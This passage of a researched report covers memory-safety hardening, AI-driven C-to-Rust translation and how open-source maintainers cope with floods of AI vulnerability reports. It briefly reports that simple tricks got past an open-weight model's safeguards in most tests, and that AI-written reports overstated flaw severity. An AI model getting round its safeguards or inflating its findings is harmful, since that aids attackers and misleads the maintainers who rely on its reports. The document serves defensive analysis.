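A patch removes one flaw, and only after somebody has found it. Changing the compiler or the programming language can remove a whole vulnerability class, a family of flaws with one cause, including those nobody has found. The largest class in C and C++ is memory-safety violations, in which a program reads or writes memory outside what it was given. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to these violations.

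Unlike a patch, a hardened version doesn't point attackers to any particular flaw. In the earlier break-even model, if attackers find 30% of flaws unaided and half of all systems update in time, patching raises exposure from 300 to 396 per 1,000 flaws. With hardening, attackers can use only the flaws they find themselves, and the blocked ones only on systems that haven't updated. Suppose hardening blocks 700 of the 1,000 flaws and nobody patches the rest. Exposure then falls to

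700 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3 = 195

This calculation is somewhat optimistic. It assumes that hardening adds no new flaws, and attackers could learn something from the lines that programmers had to change.

### One overflow in three versions

The function that reads patients' names in the medical image library overflowed when it copied the name. Written as a loop, the copying step looks like this:

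```c
void copy_name(char *out, const char *name, size_t len) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        out[i] = name[i];
}
```

C keeps no record of how much room `out` has. If `out` holds 64 bytes and the file supplies 200, the loop writes the other 136 over whatever comes next in memory. In Wallach's example, a program that checks a password reserves eight bytes for the input, and a longer input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right.

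In the second version, a programmer has told the compiler how much room there is:

```c
void copy_name(char *__counted_by(room) out, size_t room,
               const char *__counted_by(len) name, size_t len) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        out[i] = name[i];  /* compiler adds: if (i >= room) trap(); */
}
```

The annotation `__counted_by` belongs to `-fbounds-safety`, an extension of C for the compiler Clang. When the extension is on, the compiler adds a check wherever the program uses a pointer with this annotation. LLVM, the project that develops Clang, states in its overview *-fbounds-safety* that an access outside the bounds becomes a deterministic trap, which means the program always stops before it touches that memory.

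The same function in Rust, a memory-safe language, needs no annotation:

```rust
fn copy_name(out: &mut [u8], name: &[u8]) {
    for i in 0..name.len() {
        out[i] = name[i];  // stops if i is past the end of out
    }
}
```

Here `out` carries its own length, so a programmer can't forget to supply it. The program panics (Rust's term for a controlled stop) at the 65th byte. In all three versions, the programmer hasn't decided what to do with a name that is too long, but an attacker can use that mistake to overwrite memory only in the first.

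Rust also prevents errors that bounds checks miss. A program may release memory and then keep using it through an old pointer, even though something else is now stored there. In Rust every piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler rejects code in which a reference could outlast the data it refers to. Protection beyond bounds checks matters because out-of-bounds errors account for only 40% of the memory-safety exploits seen in real attacks over a decade, according to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024).

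### Hardening existing code

Adding the annotations takes work. Clang's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* recommends converting a program one file at a time, since programmers also have to fix the errors the compiler reports. Popa and Flynn describe how CodeMender added annotations to parts of the image library libwebp. In one example, it resolved a compiler error about a pointer called `bit_depths`. It also corrected new errors and test failures caused by its own annotations.

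In 2023, attackers used CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, to break into iPhones without the victim clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made this flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts, "unexploitable forever".

The claim is plausible, because the checks detect this kind of error. But Google doesn't describe running the old exploit against an annotated version, or say how much of libwebp CodeMender covered. "Unexploitable" can only mean that an attacker could no longer run commands, since a malicious image would still crash the program that opened it. The annotations also protect only those who compile the library with the extension switched on.

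Hardened libraries need less work, because C++ programs usually take their lists and text strings from a standard library, and a check added there protects every program recompiled with it. Google turned on such checks for Chrome in 2022 and later made them the default on its servers, including those for Search, Gmail and Maps (Google, 2024). They slowed Google's services by 0.30% on average. Google has around a billion lines of C++ and concluded that fuzzing and sanitizers could show the size of the problem but not solve it on that scale (Google, 2025).

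### New code in Rust: Android

Android has the longest public record of a large project writing its new code in Rust. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in it, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. The comparison is uneven, since people have had longer to find flaws in the older code and the Rust figure is based on a single case. But even if the Rust code contained another 50 flaws of this kind, it would have about ten per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

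That one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before release. It was in an `unsafe` block, where Rust lets programmers do things that the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks. The two routes work well together, because even without the fix, the flaw would have been unexploitable on devices with Android's hardened memory allocator, which puts off-limits zones around large pieces of memory.

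These figures come from Android's shift to writing new code in Rust, so they don't show that old C code becomes equally safe when an AI system translates it.

### Translating old code with AI

Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR programme, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of old code, or $1,000 a line. TRACTOR began in June 2025 and pays six teams to automate the rewriting. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the translated code should be as good as what a skilled Rust programmer would write.

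Older translators apply fixed rules. The best known, C2Rust, reproduces the C code almost line by line. Its output often behaves like the original, but most of it is unsafe Rust, where an overflow can be as dangerous as in C. The output is also unidiomatic, meaning it looks like C written in Rust syntax and is hard for Rust programmers to maintain.

A language model can instead write new Rust from the C. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe how Intel's translator does this:

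1. Ordinary software works out which parts of the C program depend on which, and starts with those that the others need.
2. A language model receives one function or data structure, along with related Rust code and examples of how the C program uses it.
3. The compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code, and the model tries again.
4. A thin wrapper lets the remaining C code call the new Rust. If the mixed program fails its tests, the model translates that part again.
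5. When everything is in Rust, IDEAS removes the wrappers, which do need unsafe code. C programs can then no longer use the result directly.

Intel showed how much step 4 matters by leaving out the tests for libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust for roughly $2,500 in model fees. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but the command that shows who wrote each line of a file crashed immediately. In one place the Rust compared two memory addresses instead of what was stored there, and several file functions were empty. A developer working with an AI agent got the program through its benchmark in about eight hours, for another $6.50.

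Two other recent systems give the model more freedom. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes ACTOR, a system built for TRACTOR that lets an agent plan the whole translation and write its own tests against the C code. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, which strips a program down to its simplest working version, translates that, and then restores the features one by one.

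| Translator | Material | Result | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust (fixed rules) | 338 TRACTOR cases | 204 passed | 70% |
| ACTOR | The same 338 cases | 325 passed | 50% |
| ACTOR | 87 projects from CRUST-Bench | 56 passed | 1% |
| IDEAS | 80 TRACTOR projects | 75 passed | None, apart from wrappers |
| Reboot | Six language interpreters | 62% to 92% of unseen tests passed | None |

The figure of 325 is less impressive than it looks, because 128 of the 338 cases are versions of one program for digital signatures. The figure of 56 understates performance, because in 21 of the other projects the tests expected results that the original C doesn't produce either.

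Half of ACTOR's code for TRACTOR was unsafe, mainly because existing C programs had to work with the translated libraries without being changed. This requirement is hard to avoid in practice because a hospital's software supplier, for example, is more likely to adopt a new image library if nothing else has to change. But Rust's guarantees are weakest where it connects to old C code.

Large programs are still difficult to translate. DARPA's evaluators tested all six teams' translators on libgit2, and only one team produced something "even close to correct". According to Schesch and Ernst, that was ACTOR.

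AI rewrites have nevertheless reached widely used software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* covers Bun, a set of JavaScript tools with 22 million downloads a month. Its developers used AI to move it from Zig, another language without memory safety, to Rust.

### Does the new program do the same job?

AI translators usually check their Rust against the original C with differential testing, which compares the two programs' outputs on the same inputs. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) repeated this for 11 translators with new inputs and found faults in released translations from all 11. Hassnain counted 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. One translation of `tail`, a tool that prints the end of a file, printed the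 last three lines when asked for the last three bytes.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the difference.

Some of the 11 systems date from 2024, and not every defect is serious. ACTOR had counted 26 faulty translations as correct, but 14 of them differ from the C code only in how they read numbers, for example when a number has a space before it. But Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of planted errors, depending on the system, so there are probably more than 160 defects.

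Reboot shows the same gap. All six of its interpreters passed every test they were given during translation, but the worst passed 62% of the tests that Wang and colleagues had held back.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found another kind of fault in translations of GNU coreutils, a collection of basic command-line tools. It reports that newer translation techniques removed some unsafe code but often added risks of panics, slower performance and problems when several parts of a program run at once.

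A translated image library can therefore be free of the old memory flaws and still mix up two patients. The maintainer would be replacing a program that people have used for years with one that nobody has used. Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the two programs are equivalent than to produce the translation, partly because many old programs have poor tests.

### The Great Refactor

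*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a non-profit organisation that would secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 by using AI to translate key open-source libraries into Rust. The organisation would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and a history of severe flaws, check the translations, and help maintainers and users to switch. The project would cost about $100 million over five years.

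That is $1 a line, a thousandth of the estimate Wallach cites. Model fees would fit easily, since Reboot's were 6 to 11 cents per line of C. The proposal sets aside about 70% of the money for expert staff, or $700 per thousand lines. At $100 an hour, that would pay for seven hours of work per thousand lines, including time spent winning over maintainers. That could be enough for a simple library with good tests, but it is tight for one that needs new tests first.

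The institute estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Each flaw avoided would save $27,000 on average, so to save $2 billion the libraries would have to contain about 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or 740 per million lines. Android's older code had about 1,000 per million, so the number is believable. But the savings depend on users installing the new libraries, which the institute calls a remaining bottleneck.

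### Proofs instead of tests

A proof can cover every input to a program, including those that tests miss. In formal verification, people state mathematically what a program should do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program does it. Firefox has included encryption code with such proofs since 2017. The work required has mostly limited the method to small, critical programs. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines of C, took about 20 person-years.

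A translation is easier to specify, because the original program can serve as the specification. *Heimdall* (2026) accepts an AI translation only if a symbolic check finds it equivalent to the original. It works on eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a similar TRACTOR tool for C programs that do several things at once. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes another TRACTOR team, with a $5 million award, that combines language models with formal methods from the start.

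A formal check can also pass without proving anything. Hassnain found 21 faulty translations that had passed the formal checker of a system called VERT. The checker never reached the line that compares the translation with the original C program. One translation returned 9 where the original returned 15.

### Flaws and costs that remain

Neither route removes logic errors. A perfect translation of the hospital's system would still let people with expired accounts open scans, and so would a version with bounds checks. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety. The Institute for Progress expects attackers to turn to other methods, such as deceiving employees, as memory flaws become rarer.

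Vander Stoep replies that memory flaws are unusually powerful because attackers can combine several of them to get round other defences. A browser's sandbox, for instance, is more effective if an attacker who breaks into it cannot find a second flaw to escape through.

Bounds checks slow programs down less than they used to. Clang's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* explains that the compiler can remove a check if it can prove that the index always stays within bounds. Translated programs can slow down more. Five of Reboot's six interpreters were 28% to 51% slower than the C versions on a typical test, though Wang and colleagues had not tried to optimise them. That would hardly matter when a hospital opens a single image, but it might in a device that has to react within milliseconds.

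After a rewrite, maintainers also have to look after code in a language they may not know. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, but volunteers don't have Google's training courses or experienced colleagues. Annotations have an advantage here because the code remains C. Neither approach protects devices whose operators never install the new version.

### A crash instead of a takeover

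Suppose a controller that opens and closes circuit breakers in an electrical substation has a buffer that an overlong network message can overflow. With the original C code, an attacker might use this to run commands, open breakers at a chosen moment and send false readings to the control room. In the hardened version, the same message stops the program. If the controller takes 20 seconds to restart, an attacker who sends three messages a minute can keep it from operating.

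The utility is still better off in most cases, because the attacker can no longer choose what the controller does and a crash is easier to notice than a false reading. If the breakers stay as they are and engineers can operate them by hand, the damage may be small. But if the controller is supposed to disconnect an overheating line, a crash at the wrong time could destroy equipment. An attacker could also send the message to hundreds of controllers at once. So blocking takeovers may not be enough to prevent severe harm.

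Checks can even cause failures without an attacker. For years, the old program may have written one byte too far, into memory that nothing else used. With the check in place, that harmless mistake stops the controller. Rust programs can fail in a similar way. An outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 began when Rust stopped a program that tried to use a missing value. A utility therefore needs to test a hardened controller on realistic traffic before relying on it.

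Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how often crashes remain. They put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, and had Reboot translate it. The translation eliminated 14 of them and turned four into other kinds of failure. The other two survived, and both let an attacker exhaust the program's memory for nested function calls. Of the six heap buffer overflows, three still ended in a crash. These results may overstate how well Reboot works, since the published fixes could have been in the model's training data.

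A better program refuses the bad input and carries on. In the Rust version of `copy_name`, this takes a check before the loop and a return type that allows for errors:

```rust
    if name.len() > out.len() {
        return Err(NameTooLong);
    }
```

The code that called the function then has to deal with the error. A controller might ignore the message, keep its last setting and raise an alarm, but if the message was a genuine order to disconnect a line, ignoring it could be dangerous. An engineer who knows the substation has to decide how the controller should respond.

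## Maintainers, who must accept the fixes

A correct patch for the medical image library protects no hospital until the library's maintainer releases it. The third premise is that maintainers accept the patches they receive and release them. Few projects publish enough about this work to test the premise. The best documented project is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations.

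### From report to release

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained how his security team, which then had seven members, handles a report.

1. The team tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether an attacker could use it. This takes from hours to several days and usually involves several people. Most reports go no further.
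2. Together with the reporter, the team rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical.
3. Someone writes a patch, and the team reviews and tests it.
4. The patch goes into the next release, normally at most eight weeks away. If the flaw is serious, the team keeps the patch out of the public code until about 48 hours before the release.
5. The team writes an advisory that explains the flaw and lists the affected versions. It assigns a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, and warns the makers of open-source operating systems about a week ahead. It publishes the advisory with the release.

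A ready-made patch mainly shortens the third step, which is rarely the slow one. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg wrote that assessment takes "hours to days per issue" and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

### A fixed number of hours

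Suppose a team can spend 40 hours a week on reports and each report takes four hours, so it can handle ten a week. In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four a week, which would take up to 16 hours. In October 2026 it received about ten a day for a while, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). At that rate, 70 reports would arrive each week, and the team would handle ten and add the other 60 to its queue. If 15% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, about ten of the 70 would, and the team would get to one or two of them.

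Producing the reports costs much less than reviewing them. QuartetFuzz's model fees were about $20 for each flaw it reported, so 70 reports would cost $1,400. Reviewing them at $100 an hour would cost $28,000. Even if the team reviewed twice as fast, 50 reports a week would still go unread.

### The FFmpeg dispute

In August and September 2025, Google sent FFmpeg, a video library that relies heavily on volunteers, reports of several flaws found by Big Sleep. Most of the flaws were of low or medium severity, and Google supplied no patches, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). At the end of October, FFmpeg complained publicly about one of them. According to It's FOSS, this flaw was in the code for a LucasArts video format and affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995.

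FFmpeg's side considered this a poor use of volunteers' time. But the flaw can still be harmful even though the game is old, because an attacker can choose which format to use for a malicious file. FFmpeg aims to play every video file ever made, so it contains a lot of code that hardly anyone uses but an attacker might reach.

The two sides also disagreed about deadlines. Google gives developers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. In 2025, Project Zero began a trial of "Reporting Transparency", in which it announces early on that it has reported a flaw in a particular project. A deadline keeps developers from leaving users exposed indefinitely, and an early announcement lets companies that use the software prepare for a patch. But volunteer projects, unlike companies, may have no extra staff to assign when a deadline approaches. If the deadline passes without a patch, attackers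 learn the details of a flaw that is still open on every system that runs the software.

The argument over money was about who benefits from FFmpeg. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* says that many companies rely on FFmpeg for critical operations but have resisted funding it. Google's defenders replied that Google already helps open-source projects more than almost any other organisation, and that public quarrels could drive sponsors away. A reader on Slashdot (2025) pointed out that Chrome, YouTube and Android seem to use FFmpeg too, so Google would be publishing an unpatched flaw in its own products. That gives Google its own reason to write the patch.

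Labour was already divided this way when Google (2014) thanked developers for their hard work fixing the flaws two of its researchers had found, in an effort known as "FFmpeg and a thousand fixes". AI has since made finding flaws much faster, but volunteers have about the same number of hours to fix them. FFmpeg had the stronger argument on patches, since Google could have supplied them without giving up its deadlines. In July 2026 Google began supplying patches for memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds.

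### How curl's verdict changed

Until early 2026, curl's main problem was false reports. Stenberg's slides describe one that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that had never happened. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters also failed, since they could open new accounts. On 1 February, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

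By April, Stenberg was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that false reports were no longer the problem. According to daily.dev's summary of it, nearly all reports showed signs of AI, about 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities, and the number of reports had doubled again. Stenberg told etn.se that better tools were the main reason (*New problem*). In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying he was working more than ever. By October, he had stopped calling the reports "slop" because they were typically correct, though much too wordy (*ignore the slop*, Stenberg, 2026).

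People from dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, reported the same trend in an informal poll that Stenberg ran on the social network Mastodon. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll can't show how common the problem is.

The most detailed test came in November, when the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

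| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described something that needed fixing, but only five described a vulnerability. Stenberg judged that the reports were of high quality but used the term "vulnerability" far too loosely. The confirmation rate is low partly because curl has raised its requirements for counting a flaw as a vulnerability. Many AI reports concern combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

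Thirteen days after the email, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems. An experienced team that has asked for reports can evidently accept fixes quickly, even if it considers most of them trivial. Stenberg says curl may leave the programme if the findings stay this minor.

### Project Glasswing's ledger

Anthropic also publishes the clearest count across many projects. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. It also scans open-source software itself and lists its findings in a public ledger. Until it can reveal the details of a finding, it publishes only a code computed from them, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details.

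Security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger contained 5,276 flaws. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). On this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

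The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes beside the ledger gives a higher figure for the same day, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched (12%). The 629 include the 217, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a patch, but it names the project in a ledger entry only when the disclosure window closes, which probably explains why the ledger lags behind the dashboard.

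The change over time supports this. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 421 patched on the dashboard. By November, the ledger count had risen by only 15 and the dashboard count by 208. The ledger's small rise seems to reflect slow record-keeping, though VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats it as a sign that fixes have stalled.

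Even 629 may be too low, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing an advisory. Some reports also need no repair, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check. Garrity found another 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

The backlog is growing. According to a post on Openwall (2026), the dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched on 22 May. The share patched has doubled since then, but the number without a known patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released about 23 patches a week over those months. At that pace, and with no new reports, they would need almost four years to patch the rest.

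In the earlier break-even example, maintainers accepted 80% of sound repairs and 80% of systems were patched in time, which cut exposure from 300 to 252. If maintainers accepted only 12% of sound repairs, exposure would fall to about 293. The final acceptance rate should be higher than 12%, because many of Anthropic's reports are recent.

Maintainers could limit the damage by repairing the worst flaws first, but the severity ratings they receive are a poor guide. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. With so many findings rated critical or high, Claude's ratings hardly help maintainers choose what to fix first. The real gap may be wider, since maintainers usually give their ratings in published advisories and may not write an advisory for a trivial flaw.

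Anthropic's explanation is that people can't check the findings fast enough. By October it had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight from the model to projects that ask for them, and produced curl's 45. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* guide says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For other projects, it would shift the backlog of unchecked reports from Anthropic to the maintainers.

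Verifying findings before reporting them may lead to more fixes. KIberblick's small scanning service, which verifies every finding, sent 120 reports to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5. But these figures are KIberblick's own, and its reports may have been older or easier to act on than Anthropic's.

### Longer or shorter secrecy

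Normally, the reporter and the maintainer keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. Since 26 October 2026, curl has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy. Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can help to assess it and check the patch. Outside researchers already check patches after each release, using AI to search for omissions.

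Attackers can also read these reports, so they now learn of a flaw before a patch exists. Stenberg accepts this only for less severe flaws. The risk seems small for curl, where only two of about 80 confirmed vulnerabilities over roughly five years were rated above medium. It would be larger for a project that often misjudges severity. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) recommends similar policies to other projects.

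The period of secrecy for serious flaws may also get shorter. Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes more sense when attackers have similar tools and may find the same flaw in the meantime. But with a release every eight weeks, a report that arrives on a random day has a 46% chance of arriving more than 30 days before the next release. The maintainers would then have to make an extra release, which curl's policy allows for serious flaws.

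### Patches, refusals and money

Google presents the patches it attaches to OSS-Fuzz reports as a way to reduce maintainers' work. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches aren't worth the time it takes to review them, and promise to send only patches Google is highly confident in. At curl, a few of Anthropic's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix from an overlong report. The one report that was completely wrong recommended replacing sound code with code that had the flaw it warned about. If assessing a report takes four hours and writing the patch takes one, a perfect patch saves only a fifth of the work. OSS-Fuzz reports may be quicker to assess because they include an input that reproduces the crash.

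Some projects limit what they accept. After a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI. It also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words. Google respects maintainers' wishes by promising to send no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, but others can still search the same public code with AI. A project that refuses AI-written patches may therefore receive as many reports as before, and its maintainers may have to write every repair themselves.

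Money helps maintainers only if it pays for work that shortens their queue, such as review. Rewards for finding flaws, or the up to $15,000 that Google pays for fuzzing harnesses, can lengthen it. Reviewing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take about 17,800 hours at four hours each, or nine people working for a year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.8 million, which is little for the companies that rely on the software.

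Reviewers are harder to find than money, because they have to know the code. Some of curl's developers earn money by selling support for it, but a volunteer with another job may have no time for more paid work. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced they will stop work on it in April 2027. In *Daniel's week* (16 October 2026), Stenberg doesn't link their decision to AI reports. He thinks a new team is unlikely to appear by April, and without one curl may have to drop its support for the library.

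## Who gets the tools first and who installs the fixes

The hospital still runs the old version of the medical image library after the maintainer releases a patch. The fourth premise is that operators install patches before attackers strike. AI developers try to make this easier by giving defenders their best models first. This adaptation window helps only defenders who finish hardening their systems before attackers get similar models.

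Suppose the window lasts 180 days. The library's developers get the new model after 30 days and take 60 more to find the flaw and release a patch. The scanner's manufacturer takes 60 days to approve the update, and the hospital waits another 45 for a free slot. It installs the patch on day 195, although nobody was especially slow. By then, attackers have had the model for 15 days and have been able to study the patch for 105. A phone that updates itself overnight would have been patched before the window closed.

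### How long the window lasts

A developer can delay the spread of a capability but probably can't stop it, because AI gets cheaper so quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes two ways to gain more time to prepare. Developers can hold back open releases for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier.

Defenders lose their head start for good when someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability, because anyone can download it and run it without safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models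 released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks.

Those results couldn't show how soon open models would catch up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. But its successor, GLM-5.3, was out by mid-September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's tests.

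Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar outside estimate, based on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The gap may be narrower for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary ones.

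Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the window for hacking, but some attackers don't have to wait that long. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that a state may build its own model or copy a closed one by training on its answers. The window is also shorter for any defender who gets access late.

The first large test of the idea was Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during the head start, according to Fasano and colleagues. That number doesn't show how many they repaired in their own products. Open-source maintainers have so far patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and operators still have to install the patches.

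One reply is that defenders will always have a newer model than attackers, so a new window opens as each one closes. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. It works best for a company like Google, which can run its newest model over its own code and install the repairs itself. A better model in Google's data centre doesn't update a hospital's software, which the supplier may have last updated two years ago.

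### The Fairwind Program

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026, a few days after it had joined over 100 companies in calling for a surge in AI-powered defence. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reports that they spoke of a narrow "defenders' window". Flynn used the term "adaptation window" in announcing Fairwind, and named three groups that get access first:

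- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- technology platforms whose software many other organisations use

More than 650 partners had joined by the launch. The main offer is CodeMender with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, but only "a set of" partners get this model, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google doesn't say how many. In November, Google offered Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, as Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports.

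Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with Google's publicly available models. They can also buy AI Threat Defense, which scans a company's systems with several AI models and uses agents to rewrite and test the faulty code, according to The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks*.

Partners have to pass a background check, use the model only for defence or research, and restrict it to internal security staff with strong logins. A bank can easily meet these terms, but a water utility with a two-person IT department may have no security staff to give the model to. Applicants also go through a Google Cloud account team, which a volunteer who maintains an open-source library is unlikely to have. These volunteers may receive CodeMender's patches through OSS-Fuzz, but they can't choose what CodeMender works on.

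Access might not help the small utility much anyway, because CodeMender repairs source code and the utility buys finished programs whose code it usually never sees. The utility would gain more if the manufacturer of its pump controllers joined and repaired the flaws for every customer. Google's third group fits this reasoning, and Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest starting with organisations that reach many others, such as cloud providers and companies that run security for their clients.

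Google's launch announcement includes endorsements from partners but gives no figures for flaws repaired, time saved or attacks prevented. The partners' head start over attackers may also have been small. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 15 days after Fairwind began, so from then on their lead was limited to what Google's model could do that GLM-5.3 couldn't.

### One patch on its way to a scanner

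The hospital first has to find out that it uses the image library. It never installed the library itself, but the scanner, the image archive and the doctors' viewing program may each contain a copy. Some suppliers provide a list of the components in their products. Without one, the hospital has to ask each supplier or wait for a warning.

The hospital usually can't replace the library on its own either. The scanner's manufacturer has to build the new version into its software, check that the images come out the same, and approve the update for each model. The hospital then tests whether the updated scanner still works with its archive and patient records. Ee and Kraprayoon illustrate the danger of a faulty update with one from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

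Next the hospital needs an hour without patients and someone who can restore the old version if the new one fails. This step can be harder at a water utility because a treatment plant runs day and night. Staff may have to take over chlorine dosing by hand before the controller can restart, and a small plant may have only one person on duty.

Some equipment never gets a patch. The manufacturer may have closed or ended support, or the controller may have too little memory for the new version. A new MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, so a hospital may keep a working one for years after its last update. The hospital can put the scanner on a separate part of the network that only a few computers can reach. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to take over one of those computers first to reach the scanner.

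AI could speed up some of this work, such as searching a network for copies of the library or deciding which patches matter most, but the hospital would still have to find an hour when the scanner isn't in use. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

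### How long operators take

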